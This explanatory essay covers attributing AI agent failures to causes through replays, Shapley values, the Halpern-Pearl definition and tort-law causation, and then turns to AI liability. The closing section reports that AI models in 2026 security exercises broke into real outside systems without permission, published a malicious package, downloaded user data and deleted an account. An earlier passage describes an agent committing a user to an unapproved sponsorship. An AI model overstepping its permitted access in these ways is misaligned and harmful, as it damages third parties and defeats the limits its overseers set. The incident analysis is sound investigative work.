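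Prefix values can also help decide when to restart an agent. The researchers restarted 30 of the failed runs from scratch at the point where that looked better than continuing. The new runs succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 percent for continuing. They estimated that restarting wherever a model flagged a mistake would have lowered the overall success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the newest models also flagged mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

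A large drop does not show that the agent made a mistake at that step. The history includes what the tool returned, so the drop of 0.5 at the search combines the effects of the agent's query and the shop's outdated index. To separate these effects, the investigator has to replay the same query with a different result.

Some failed runs should get no decisive step. *Before the Fall* (2026) compares the chance of failure from later points in a run with the chance from the start. Of 25 natural failures by tool-using agents, 13 had a later point where failure became more likely. In 5, the agent was already failing from the start, and 7 gave unstable results when replayed. The paper argues that investigators should report this uncertainty rather than assign every failure a single root cause.

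### When naming the last step scores well

Researchers often test these methods against labelled benchmarks, but some labels can be guessed without reading the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step. It was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time on three sets of failures from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

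The rule scored well because of how the researchers defined the labels. They called an action decisive if, after it, even the correct actions could no longer produce the right database. But most of these agents failed by giving up, often by handing the customer to a human, and so had done nothing irreversible. For those runs, the label was the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. In a larger set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive action in only 66. When the researchers scored only failures with a confirmed action, naming the last step did little better than chance.

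The share of failures with such an action varied from 0 to 87 percent across agents and benchmarks. On Who&When, which uses labels from human annotators, always picking the last step as the decisive one is correct in only 12 percent of runs from hand-built systems, and always picking the first is correct in 16 percent of runs from automatically generated systems.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the score of the best such rule from a method's accuracy. The best published accuracy on the automatically generated runs is 52 percent, and most of it remains after this subtraction. On the runs from hand-built systems, the best result in the original Who&When paper was 9 percent, which is worse than always naming the last step.

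A model can also score low because its definition of the decisive step differs from the one used for the labels. On two sets of airline failures, one judge model picked the labelled step in 41 percent and 5 percent of cases. Its scores rose to 85 and 31 percent after the researchers told it that the decisive step in an abandoned task is where the agent gives up.

Testing whether correct actions could still succeed is also different from measuring a prefix value. After the reviewer approves, a perfect agent could still refuse to pay, so if the shop can't get the money back, the payment is the decisive action. But the actual agent always pays after this approval, so its chance of success is already zero once the reviewer approves.

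### Two errors that combine

Two errors can combine in two basic ways. In the first, the overpayment happens only if the agent misses the old date on the page and the reviewer fails to check the amount. In the second, the agent uses the outdated cap and also refunds items that were not damaged, and either error is enough to cause an overpayment. Suppose that in each case both errors occurred in the recorded run, and that each occurs independently with probability 0.3 whenever its step is redrawn.

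The investigator can keep either error as recorded and redraw the other step. The table gives the probability of an overpayment for each combination.

| Errors kept as recorded | Both errors needed | Either error enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51 |
| Only the first | 0.3 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0.3 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When both errors are needed, redrawing one step and freezing the other lowers the probability of a loss from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps together has an effect of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Correcting either error prevents the loss, so adding the separate effects double-counts the cases where both are corrected.

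When either error alone is enough to cause the overpayment, redrawing one step doesn't change the outcome, because the other error remains. Each step's separate effect is 0, but redrawing both steps has an effect of 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. This is called overdetermination, and an investigator who tests one step at a time will find no cause.

The Shapley value divides the total by averaging over the orders in which the errors could be added. For two errors, each share is the average of two effects: what the error adds when the other step is redrawn, and what it adds when the other error is already in place. The first error's share is therefore

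½[v(first) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(second)],

where v is the probability of an overpayment with the named errors kept. This gives:

- Both needed: ½(0.3 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.3) = ½(0.21 + 0.7) = 0.455
- Either enough: ½(1 − 0.51) + ½(1 − 1) = ½(0.49 + 0) = 0.245

The second error gets the same share by symmetry, so the shares add up to 0.91 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. *Causal Agent Replay* tested its estimator on the first case with a third, irrelevant step added. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which add up to 0.909 before rounding.

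Rules that pick a single step choose between these two equal errors only by their order. If the failure requires both errors, the chance of success is 0.91 before the first, 0.7 after it and 0 after the second. The second error causes the larger drop and is also the last point where a redraw helps, so both rules select it. If either error is enough to cause the failure, the chance of success falls from 0.49 to 0 at the first error, so both rules select that one.

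The number of replays needed to compute exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of steps. A run with 20 steps has more than a million combinations of steps to keep or redraw, and each combination must be replayed repeatedly. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore estimates the values from random orderings of the steps, each paired with its reverse, and reports a confidence interval for each step's share.

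### What the Halpern-Pearl definition keeps fixed

Shapley shares measure how much each error changes the probability of failure, but they do not identify which event produced the outcome. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. Under the but-for test, her throw was therefore not a cause, which seems wrong.

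Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, solves this by keeping some facts as they were. In the modified definition, an event X = x (or a set of events) is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables W such that, if W keeps its actual values and X changes to some other value, the outcome does not happen.
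3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. For the rocks, the model needs separate variables for throwing and hitting:

- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock has not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause by the same test, because it would matter only if Suzy's rock had missed. Her rock hit, and the definition lets the investigator hold fixed only what actually happened.

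Under the definition, we check whether holding any set of actual facts fixed reveals the dependence, with no prescribed list of facts to keep. This can require considering an unlikely world, such as one where Suzy does not throw and Billy's accurate rock still misses. *Causality Without Causal Models* defends the practice by comparing it to isolating one causal path, as in the employment discrimination cases described earlier.

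A version of the refund has the same structure as the rocks. Suppose the payment software pays any approved refund at midnight if the agent has not already paid it. The agent pays at three in the afternoon, so the midnight job does nothing. If the investigator removes the agent's payment and keeps the job inactive, as it actually was, the loss disappears, so the agent's payment caused the loss. If the investigator instead re-runs the job after removing the payment, the shop still loses the money, so preventing that payment alone would not have prevented the loss.

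Under the definition, if the failure required both errors, each is a cause. If either error alone would have been enough, only the pair is a cause, and each error is "part of a cause". Under older versions of the definition, each error would be a cause in the second case too, because the investigator could suppose that the other error had not happened. Halpern considers the new version's distinction between the two cases arguably an advantage.

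The verdict can depend on which variables the model contains, even if they only describe the same run in more or less detail. Suppose the investigator adds three variables, which record whether the overpayment arose from the cap error alone, the undamaged items alone, or both. In the actual run, the first two are false. If the investigator holds them false and has the agent use the right cap, none of the three routes produces an overpayment, so the cap error becomes a cause on its own. The same argument works for the undamaged items.

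Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, say that this dependence on modelling is the most severe problem with the approach. Halpern regards it as a feature, because including such variables means that the investigator cares how the outcome came about. That reply is reasonable when someone has chosen the variables for a purpose, but less convincing for an agent's log, where the variables may reflect what an engineer happened to record.

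Describing the outcome more exactly sometimes avoids the problem. If the wrong cap added 200 euros to the refund and the undamaged items added 100, neither error was necessary for an overpayment, but each was necessary for an overpayment of 300 euros.

Finding every cause by this definition is also difficult. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that provably finds them all, and shows that it is practical for models of up to 15 variables. The method requires the equations relating the variables, which an investigator usually doesn't have for a language model. For a long agent run, the definition is more useful for testing a few suspected causes than for searching the whole record.

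### Actions in situations the agent never faced

Changing an early action in a run can change the situation in which the agent makes later decisions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) argue in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that definitions of causation do not adequately account for this.

In their example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water is not already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Saving the victim would require changing the first action and also stopping the assassin from acting at the second chance. The but-for test therefore counts the assassin's inaction at the second chance as part of the cause of death. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition avoids this by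 holding that inaction fixed, so that only poisoning the water at the first chance is a cause.

The modified definition can still make a similar error. Suppose the refund agent opens the outdated policy page and, as always, attaches nothing to its message. The reviewer rejects the refund only if the agent attaches the current page. Opening the current page would not help by itself, because the agent would still attach nothing. Attaching the outdated page would not help either. Both actions have to change, so the definition counts them together as the cause.

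But the agent never had the current page, so it never had to decide whether to attach it. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a condition called counterfactual eligibility, under which an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that step in the imagined run that avoids the outcome. Opening the outdated page meets this condition. Attaching nothing does not, because the agent would have had the current page in the imagined run, so it becomes a background condition. The conclusion is then that opening the outdated page caused the loss, assuming the agent would have attached the current one.

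That describes what the agent did wrong more fairly, since attaching an outdated page would have achieved nothing. But it could mislead someone planning a repair, because a better search would not help an agent that habitually attaches nothing. An investigator who uses this condition should therefore report the background assumptions along with the cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how often the problem arises in a card game where two cooperating agents bid for prizes. In half of the games with 12 agent actions, the modified definition wrongly included at least two of those actions in causes. The but-for test did worse. These counts use the researchers' own condition as the standard, so they measure how often the definitions disagree but don't establish which one is right.

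Their second objection is that the definition lets investigators freeze actions that would have changed. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this puts poison in the wine. If the poison stays in the wine, moving the antidote there saves the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death under the modified definition. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that the bodyguard's choice was not a cause, because the bodyguard could not have saved the victim by choosing differently. Freezing the assassin's action has the same effect as keeping a reviewer's original reply after changing the message it answered.

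### Why a Shapley share is not a share of blame

Shapley values measure marginal contributions and do not identify the causes of a particular event, as Woydt and colleagues note. Treating them as shares of blame can therefore be misleading, even though they are fractions of a known total. In the rock-throwing example, suppose each child throws with probability 0.3 when the decision is redrawn. The bottle shatters if either throws, so the calculation is the same as for two errors that are each enough to cause the failure. Suzy and Billy both get 0.245, although only Suzy's rock hit the bottle.

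The shares also depend on how often the agent makes the same mistake. In the case where both errors are needed, suppose each error occurs with probability 0.9 when redrawn, instead of 0.3. The total effect falls to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and each share falls from 0.455 to 0.095. If the agent always makes the errors, both shares are 0. The same recorded errors get smaller shares when the agent is less reliable. Smaller shares make sense for predicting whether another attempt will help, but not for assigning blame. Comparing each error with a correct action, instead of a redrawn one, would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide what counts as correct.

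Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which depends on how many actions would have to change, can also be lower for an agent with worse intentions. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that an assassin who would have used a second chance gets a degree of 1/2, while one with no backup plan gets 1. Their own measure gives both assassins 1 because an agent's later misdeeds do not lower its responsibility.

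Some of the combinations used to compute a Shapley value could never occur in a real run. To calculate an early search's share, the investigator has to redraw the search but keep later actions as recorded. The new search may find the current policy, yet the agent still writes that the outdated page permits 400 euros. The share then partly reflects how other components respond to a message the agent would not have sent.

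Blame also doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. Two people who each did something sufficient for a harm could both be fully to blame for it. Shapley shares, however, must sum to the total effect, so a larger share for one contributor means less for the others.

Finally, the calculation ignores what each contributor knew. In the case where both errors are needed, the agent and the reviewer each get a share of 0.455. If the agent had seen the dated page and the reviewer had received only one line, most people would blame the agent more. Swapping what they saw would not change the shares, as long as the error rates stayed the same.

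## What courts hold fixed in the but-for test

A court usually decides whether a careless act caused someone's harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. The court can't replay the event, so it has to infer from evidence what everyone else would have done. Courts use different rules for the injured person, the defendant and outsiders.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, sets out the but-for test in section 26. Conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred "absent the conduct" (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*). The person claiming compensation must normally show that this is more likely than not.

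### Replacing the careless act

"Absent the conduct" does not say what should take the conduct's place. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, breaks the test into four steps:

1. Identify the injury.
2. Identify the conduct that was allegedly careless.
3. Imagine that conduct corrected just enough to make it careful, and change nothing else.
4. Ask whether the injury would probably have been avoided.

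If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, for example, the court imagines the same driver travelling at a safe speed. The driver may argue that the car still would not have stopped in time, and a jury then decides whether that is right.

The instruction to "change nothing else" rules out additional changes, such as giving the driver better brakes, but it allows later events to differ from the record. The slower car stops sooner, and the pedestrian may get across. In the terms used for replays, the court idealises the careless act and lets its consequences follow.

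The legal scholar Glanville Williams thought courts should only subtract the careless act, without inventing anything in its place. Teng (2026), in *Loss Counterfactuals*, objects that something always takes its place, since someone who doesn't take the train to London must do something else. For the same reason, a replay of an agent's failure needs a specific replacement action.

There may also be several careful acts that could replace the defendant's breach. In a 2025 case, the British judge Lord Leggatt suggested making the smallest change that complies with the duty, so a court would imagine a driver who did 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone doing 30, not 29. Teng would use this only as a starting point, which could be displaced by evidence of what the defendant would really have done. In *Robbins v Bexley*, a council had failed to prune some poplar trees. Its past practice was to cut them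 back further than the law required, so the court could find that it would have done so again.

These approaches could give different results for the refund agent. The smallest careful change might be for the agent to mention the policy page's date to the reviewer. But if the agent's logs show that it always attaches the page when it mentions a date, Teng's approach would include the attachment too.

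### Which "one thing" to change

In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court said the but-for test tells courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Employers had fired people for being gay or transgender, and the Court had to decide whether this violated a law against firing someone because of their sex. The Court imagined two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men. If the employer fires only the man, changing his sex would have saved his job, so his sex is a but-for cause of the firing.

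An outcome can have several but-for causes. The Court's example is a collision that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn. Either driver could have prevented it, so each mistake is a but-for cause.

What counts as "one thing" depends on how we describe the person. According to the legal blog Notice & Comment, the majority relied on two facts about Gerald Bostock, that he is a man and that he is attracted to men. If we change the first and keep the second, we get a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired. We could instead describe him as attracted to his own sex. If we keep that fixed and change his sex, we get a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Justice Alito's dissent treats sexual orientation as a separate characteristic from sex, which fits the second description.

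Kohler-Hausmann and Dembroff (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, argue that the Court's version of the test is ambiguous and misapplies principles from tort law. They also think it tends to narrow the reach of antidiscrimination law, even though Bostock won. The choice of description had already shaped the oral argument, which centred on two employees who each say they have just married their partner Bill, according to Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*. This example holds "married Bill" fixed, but one could instead hold fixed "married someone of the same sex".

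An accident case usually avoids this problem because the duty of care determines what should replace the careless act, whereas no similar standard determines what should replace a person's sex. The same problem arises if an investigator gives the refund agent the current policy page, because the agent's message could either keep the recorded amount of 400 euros or still match the page, which would change the amount to 100. But the agent wrote the message after reading the page, so the investigator can have it write a new one and see what amount it gives. Nobody can do this with a person's sex and orientation, because they are not successive steps that can be rerun.

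### What people would have done

Courts try to predict what the injured person would actually have done. In *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol* (1962), a steel erector fell to his death after his employer failed to provide a safety belt. The evidence showed that he would probably not have worn one, so the claim failed. The House of Lords in effect replayed the accident with this particular worker instead of an idealised one who would have worn the belt.

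Many US courts are more generous to plaintiffs in missing-warning cases, presuming that the injured person would have read and followed an adequate warning. This presumption helps when that person has died or can offer only self-serving testimony, but it is only a default. Robertson notes that a man who admits he would not have read any warning will probably lose.

The difference matters when a claimant says that an agent should have asked them for permission. In Anthropic's test, described earlier, most of the paid testers let a planted dangerous command through. The claimant would therefore struggle under the *McWilliams* approach without evidence that they were more attentive than the testers. A US-style presumption would help them, at least until the defendant produced records of how the claimant usually handled approval requests.

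For defendants, the court considers both what they would have done and what they should have done. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to come to a child with breathing difficulties, and the child suffered brain damage. Only a breathing tube would have prevented this, and the doctor said that she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The House of Lords accepted this but also asked whether leaving the tube out would have been negligent. It decided that it would not, because a responsible body of medical opinion supported that choice, so the claim failed. If every competent doctor would have used the tube, the hospital could not have escaped liability by arguing that its doctor would have made a second mistake.

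When the outcome depends on a third party, English courts may instead put a value on the lost chance. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a company bought a business after its solicitors failed to advise it properly about a gap in its contractual protection. The company had to prove that it would probably have tried to renegotiate, but it needed to show only a real and substantial chance that the seller would have agreed.

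*Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019) confirms the boundary between the two rules. A retired miner said careless advice had cost him a payment from a compensation scheme. The UK Supreme Court held that he first had to prove he would have made an honest claim, because that depended on his own conduct. The trial judge had found that he would not have, so there was no lost chance to value.

Suppose a careful message would have given the reviewer a 40 percent chance of stopping the 300-euro overpayment, or, in another version, a 70 percent chance.

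| Whose response it is | Award at 40 percent | Award at 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's | 0 euros | 300 euros |
| A third party's, valued as a lost chance | 120 euros | 210 euros |

Both rows come from re-running the reviewer, but the first turns the resulting probability into a yes or no. An AI reviewer is not a legal person, so a court would first have to decide whose conduct its reply represents. The first row seems to fit better if the shop runs the reviewer and is also the claimant, and the second if an outside company runs it. The same replay could lead to different awards depending on who runs the reviewer.

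### Events that courts leave out

Courts sometimes exclude an event from the but-for test even though it would have happened, or did happen. In *Baker v Willoughby*, a negligent driver injured a man's leg, and an armed robber later shot the same leg, which doctors then had to amputate. The shooting did not reduce the damages the driver owed. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies*, by contrast, a man injured at work later developed an unrelated spinal disease that would have ended his working life anyway. The court took the disease into account, so his employer did not have to pay for earnings lost after it began.

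Teng explains such cases by distinguishing two kinds of counterfactual. A "would" counterfactual contains whatever would have happened without the wrong, and a "curated" one contains what a legal rule prescribes. These are close to re-running and idealising, respectively. Leaving out the robber is a curated choice, and Teng thinks it is justified because otherwise a victim of two wrongs could be left without a remedy for either.

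The world a court curates is not necessarily better than what would have happened. If a contract lets a seller deliver 10, 20 or 30 kilograms of apples and the seller delivers none, an English court assumes that the seller would have delivered 10, even if all the seller's apples were already packed in 20-kilogram crates. Teng doubts that this rule is justified when the buyer can prove what would really have happened.

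In *British Gas v Shell*, a 61 million pound claim depended on what the court held fixed. The seller could not meet its obligation to keep a certain gas reserve. The buyer argued that the seller would have used its contractual right to lower the requirement, which would have let the buyer purchase less gas under the contract and get the rest more cheaply elsewhere. The court instead assumed that the seller had met the original obligation, even though this was impossible. On that assumption, the buyer would have paid the same amount for its gas, so it had lost nothing.

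### When two causes were each enough

The but-for test fails when two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. If either fire were removed, the other would have destroyed the house anyway, so neither passes the test. Under Section 27 of the Restatement, each act still counts as a factual cause if it would have been a but-for cause in the absence of the other.

This rule follows *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota case about merging fires. According to Sebok (2024), the section clearly adopts that case's approach, including when one of the fires had an innocent origin. But being a factual cause does not determine the size of the award. Sebok explains in *Damages* that the Restatement covers this in a later part on remedies, which makes two wrongdoers both liable for all or part of the damages.

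Some courts used to avoid the problem by asking whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In a medical negligence case, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) dropped that test as unnecessarily confusing and adopted the Restatement's approach. The Massachusetts Bar Association (2021) notes that the state's courts still use the older test in cases involving asbestos and toxic substances, at least for now.

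The legal scholar Richard Wright offers a more general solution, the NESS test, under which a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In the version of the refund where the agent uses the outdated cap and also refunds undamaged items, the outdated cap and the payment are sufficient for an overpayment without the undamaged items, and the cap is necessary within that set. The same reasoning applies to the undamaged items, so each error is a cause. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, only the two errors together were a cause.

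NESS also gives the expected answer when one cause prevents another from taking effect. The midnight job that pays any refund still outstanding is not a cause of the loss, because it would have paid only if the agent had not. The agent had already paid, so no set of actual conditions made the job sufficient for the loss. The test's weakness is that someone has to know which conditions are sufficient, and when a language model behaves partly at random, there may be no set of conditions that guarantees the outcome.

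An investigator can test for section 27 by correcting the other error in every run. To test the outdated cap, the investigator has the agent refund only damaged items and compares runs with the outdated cap to runs with the current one. This comparison measures the controlled direct effect from the earlier section, with the other factor fixed at its correct value.

The same method helps with a puzzle that troubled an Alabama court in *Saunders System v Adams* (1928). A company had rented out a car with no brakes, and the driver hit someone without ever pressing the brake pedal. Correcting either failure alone would not have prevented the collision. Robertson observes that the court's reasoning would have cleared both the company and the driver. Under the method described here, each failure becomes decisive once we assume the other had been corrected.

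The scholar William Prosser proposed instead to hold each of them liable for destroying the victim's legal claim against the other. Few courts have followed him, and a later edition of his textbook dropped the idea.

Even NESS may seem too generous when many small contributions add up. In *Warren v Parkhurst* (1904), 26 mills each put waste into a creek, which became foul and useless. No single mill's waste made a noticeable difference, but the court held them liable by treating them as if they had acted together. Similarly, a company running hundreds of agents could bring down a website if each agent sent it a few requests. If the incident were replayed without one of those agents, the website would still go down.

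### Why a factual cause may not lead to liability

A but-for cause can be a coincidence. In *Berry v Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. If the car had been going slower, it would not yet have reached the tree when it fell. The court still did not blame the accident on the speeding, because speeding does not make a tree more likely to fall on a car.

Under section 29 of the Restatement, which Reynolds and Scales (2010) reprint, people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. Suppose the outdated policy page delayed a correct refund by one minute, and a bank failure during that minute lost the payment. In a replay with the current page, the loss would disappear. But the reason for keeping policy pages current is to prevent wrong refunds, not losses from bank failures, so this loss would probably fall outside the scope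 of liability.

Courts also ask whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty, whether the conduct was careless, and often whether this kind of harm was foreseeable. A replay bears on these questions only indirectly. For example, if the agent overpays in half of all runs, the company that built it would have difficulty arguing that an overpayment was unforeseeable.

### Who answers for an AI agent

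Because an AI agent cannot be sued, claimants have to sue the people or companies behind it. California now prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence. Courts still have to divide responsibility between the developer, the company that deployed the agent and the user.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user authorised. Courts would ask whether a human set an overall goal, whether the logged steps connect that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

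In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, so Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who chooses how to do the work. Responsibility would fall mainly on whoever built or deployed an agent that could commit him to this without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. If the agent had instead adopted a new goal of its own, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

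This is a sensible way to find out who failed to take precautions, but it doesn't show that the precaution would have worked. The Davos user was asleep, so a request for confirmation would at least have delayed the deal. In other cases the user might have clicked "allow" without reading, and the court would face the same question as in *McWilliams*. Judging by the earlier experiment on approval requests, stating the consequence would reverse at least a small majority of unsafe approvals. That only just meets the more-likely-than-not standard, even before allowing for sampling error.

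Logs can also be incomplete, and the company that keeps them may be the defendant. Yao would require tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and system state. If records were missing, a court could assume they would have hurt the party that controlled them, or make that party disprove the claim. Such a rule would also protect replays, which need the log to restore a run.

### How people assign fault

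Jurors may mix the but-for question with other ideas about responsibility. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. When the user had only told it to make money, participants rated the AI's causal role at 79.5 out of 100 and the user's at 50.9. When the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 62.2 for the AI and 82 for the user.

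In that second case, participants thought the theft was about as likely to have happened without the user as without the AI. They still saw the user as more of a cause and blamed the user far more than the AI (86.7 against 47.4). Their causal judgments therefore depended on more than the but-for test, perhaps including who had chosen the harmful means. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that a human did the hacking on an AI's instructions, participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than the AI.

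People also blame the AI itself, and courts have to assign that blame to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 people in the United States acted as jurors in cases about accidents involving generative AI. About 36 percent of those included in the analysis assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the deployer and the user.

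One participant first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In the second round, the participant assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user. If the victim had lost 100,000 dollars and the court reduced the award by the victim's share of fault, that change would cost the victim 15,000 dollars.

In 73 percent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Much of this shift could be people scaling up the remaining shares to reach 100 percent. After allowing for that, the effect remained in 27 percent of the verdicts. Whether either figure is a problem depends on whether the deployer should answer for everything the AI did, which Nguyen and colleagues treat as one possible view.

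They suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full award from either one. This would help if the user could not pay, but not if jurors had shifted the blame to the victim. The participants also decided alone, from short written descriptions. Real jurors discuss the evidence, and might change their minds after seeing a replay in which the victim acted differently and the harm still occurred.

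### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has made it easier to bring some of these claims. Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

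Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. For an AI agent, this could include the log, the prompts and the model version. Because the duty concerns evidence the defendant already has, a court probably could not use it to make the defendant run new replays.

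Article 10 allows courts to presume some of what a claimant would otherwise have to prove:

- If the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

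The defendant can rebut each presumption, so a replay could be more useful to a manufacturer than to a claimant. If the agent causes the same damage in nearly every run with the defect repaired, the manufacturer has good evidence that the defect made no difference.

The directive would not help the shop in the refund case. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, property damage and data loss, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. A company that has paid out too much money would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on ordinary negligence law.

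### What a replay could prove in court

Replays show how often a failure occurs, but a court has to decide what caused one particular event. US courts already face this problem with toxic substances, where a study may show that a chemical raises the rate of a disease but not which patients it made ill. According to a 2005 draft of the American Law Institute's current *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, courts generally let a jury decide that the chemical caused a particular person's illness if exposure more than doubles the risk.

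The same reasoning applies to replays. If a share p₁ of runs fail with the original action and a smaller share p₀ fail with the careful one, the probability that the original action was necessary for a given failure is at least

1 − p₀/p₁.

This exceeds one half exactly when the original action more than doubles the failure rate. For the reviewer who approves 70 percent of one-line summaries and 30 percent of fuller messages, the formula gives the lower limit of 0.57 found earlier. That meets the civil standard of proof, so the court would not need to choose between assumptions about chance.

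The size of the improvement alone is not enough to decide the claim. Suppose another reviewer approves 90 percent of one-line summaries and 50 percent of fuller messages. The fuller message again lowers the approval rate by 40 percentage points, but the one-line summary no longer doubles that rate. The probability that the summary made the difference is now between 0.44 and 0.56, so the replays do not show whether the claimant should win.

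These figures also assume that the rates are exact. With 20 runs on each side, observed rates of 70 and 30 percent are compatible with a risk anywhere from 1.1 to 4.8 times as high, at 95 percent confidence. Putting the whole range above two would take about 500 runs on each side. Courts don't necessarily require this much certainty. The American Law Institute criticises a ruling that demanded statistically significant studies in every case about the drug Bendectin, on the grounds that the law has to set its own threshold for sufficient evidence.

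In a toxic substance case, an expert who relies on a medical study has to argue that the patient resembles the people in it, with a similar dose and state of health. A replay avoids this step because it starts from the claimant's own case, provided that the investigator has restored it correctly and used the same version of the agent. The other side will challenge both conditions. US federal judges can consider a method's known error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence, and a replay certificate would give that rate for the restoration.

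The parties would probably also dispute the choice of replacement action. A claimant might pick the action that prevents the harm most often, while the defendant picks one that barely helps. The but-for test requires the action that a careful agent, or a properly designed one, would have taken. Experts would therefore have to agree on the replacement, or justify it separately, before anyone looked at the results.

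## How Anthropic replayed its 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Much of the evidence comes from replays, in which Anthropic tested whether the models would have stopped if they had seen better evidence or received clearer instructions.

### The incidents

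All four incidents happened during security exercises in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's machine. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and none specified which systems were in bounds. A configuration error had in fact left the models connected to the live internet.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and through one of them the model reached a security company's database.
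- An unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target, entered another company's system, and stopped after recognising that the company was real.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and in the worst of them it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine after trying, and failing, to abort its task. Anthropic found this case later, and its main replays cover only the first three.

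Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the Mythos 5 transcript alone contains 1,881 actions, so the investigators had to choose a few moments to replay.

### What Anthropic kept, edited and regenerated

The researchers cut a transcript at a chosen action, changed something shortly before the cut, and had the model continue from there many times. A language model then graded each continuation.

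| Part of the run | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before the cut | Kept as recorded, apart from the edit | Mythos 5's first 66 actions |
| Evidence from a tool | Edited in some replays | Added signs that a server is real, or fake |
| Instructions | Edited in some replays | An added user message that limits the exercise to named systems |
| The start of the model's next reasoning | Written by the researchers in some replays | A statement that the environment is real |
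| The model's next actions | Regenerated | One, five or up to ten turns |
| Tool outputs after the cut | Simulated by another Claude model in longer continuations | An invented reply from a server |

Anthropic used unedited replays as the control. At action 67, Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, but in unedited replays from that point, it acted outside the exercise only about 45 percent of the time.

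The baseline also depends on what the grader counts. In another test from action 67, which sampled one turn instead of five, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77 percent of the time. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

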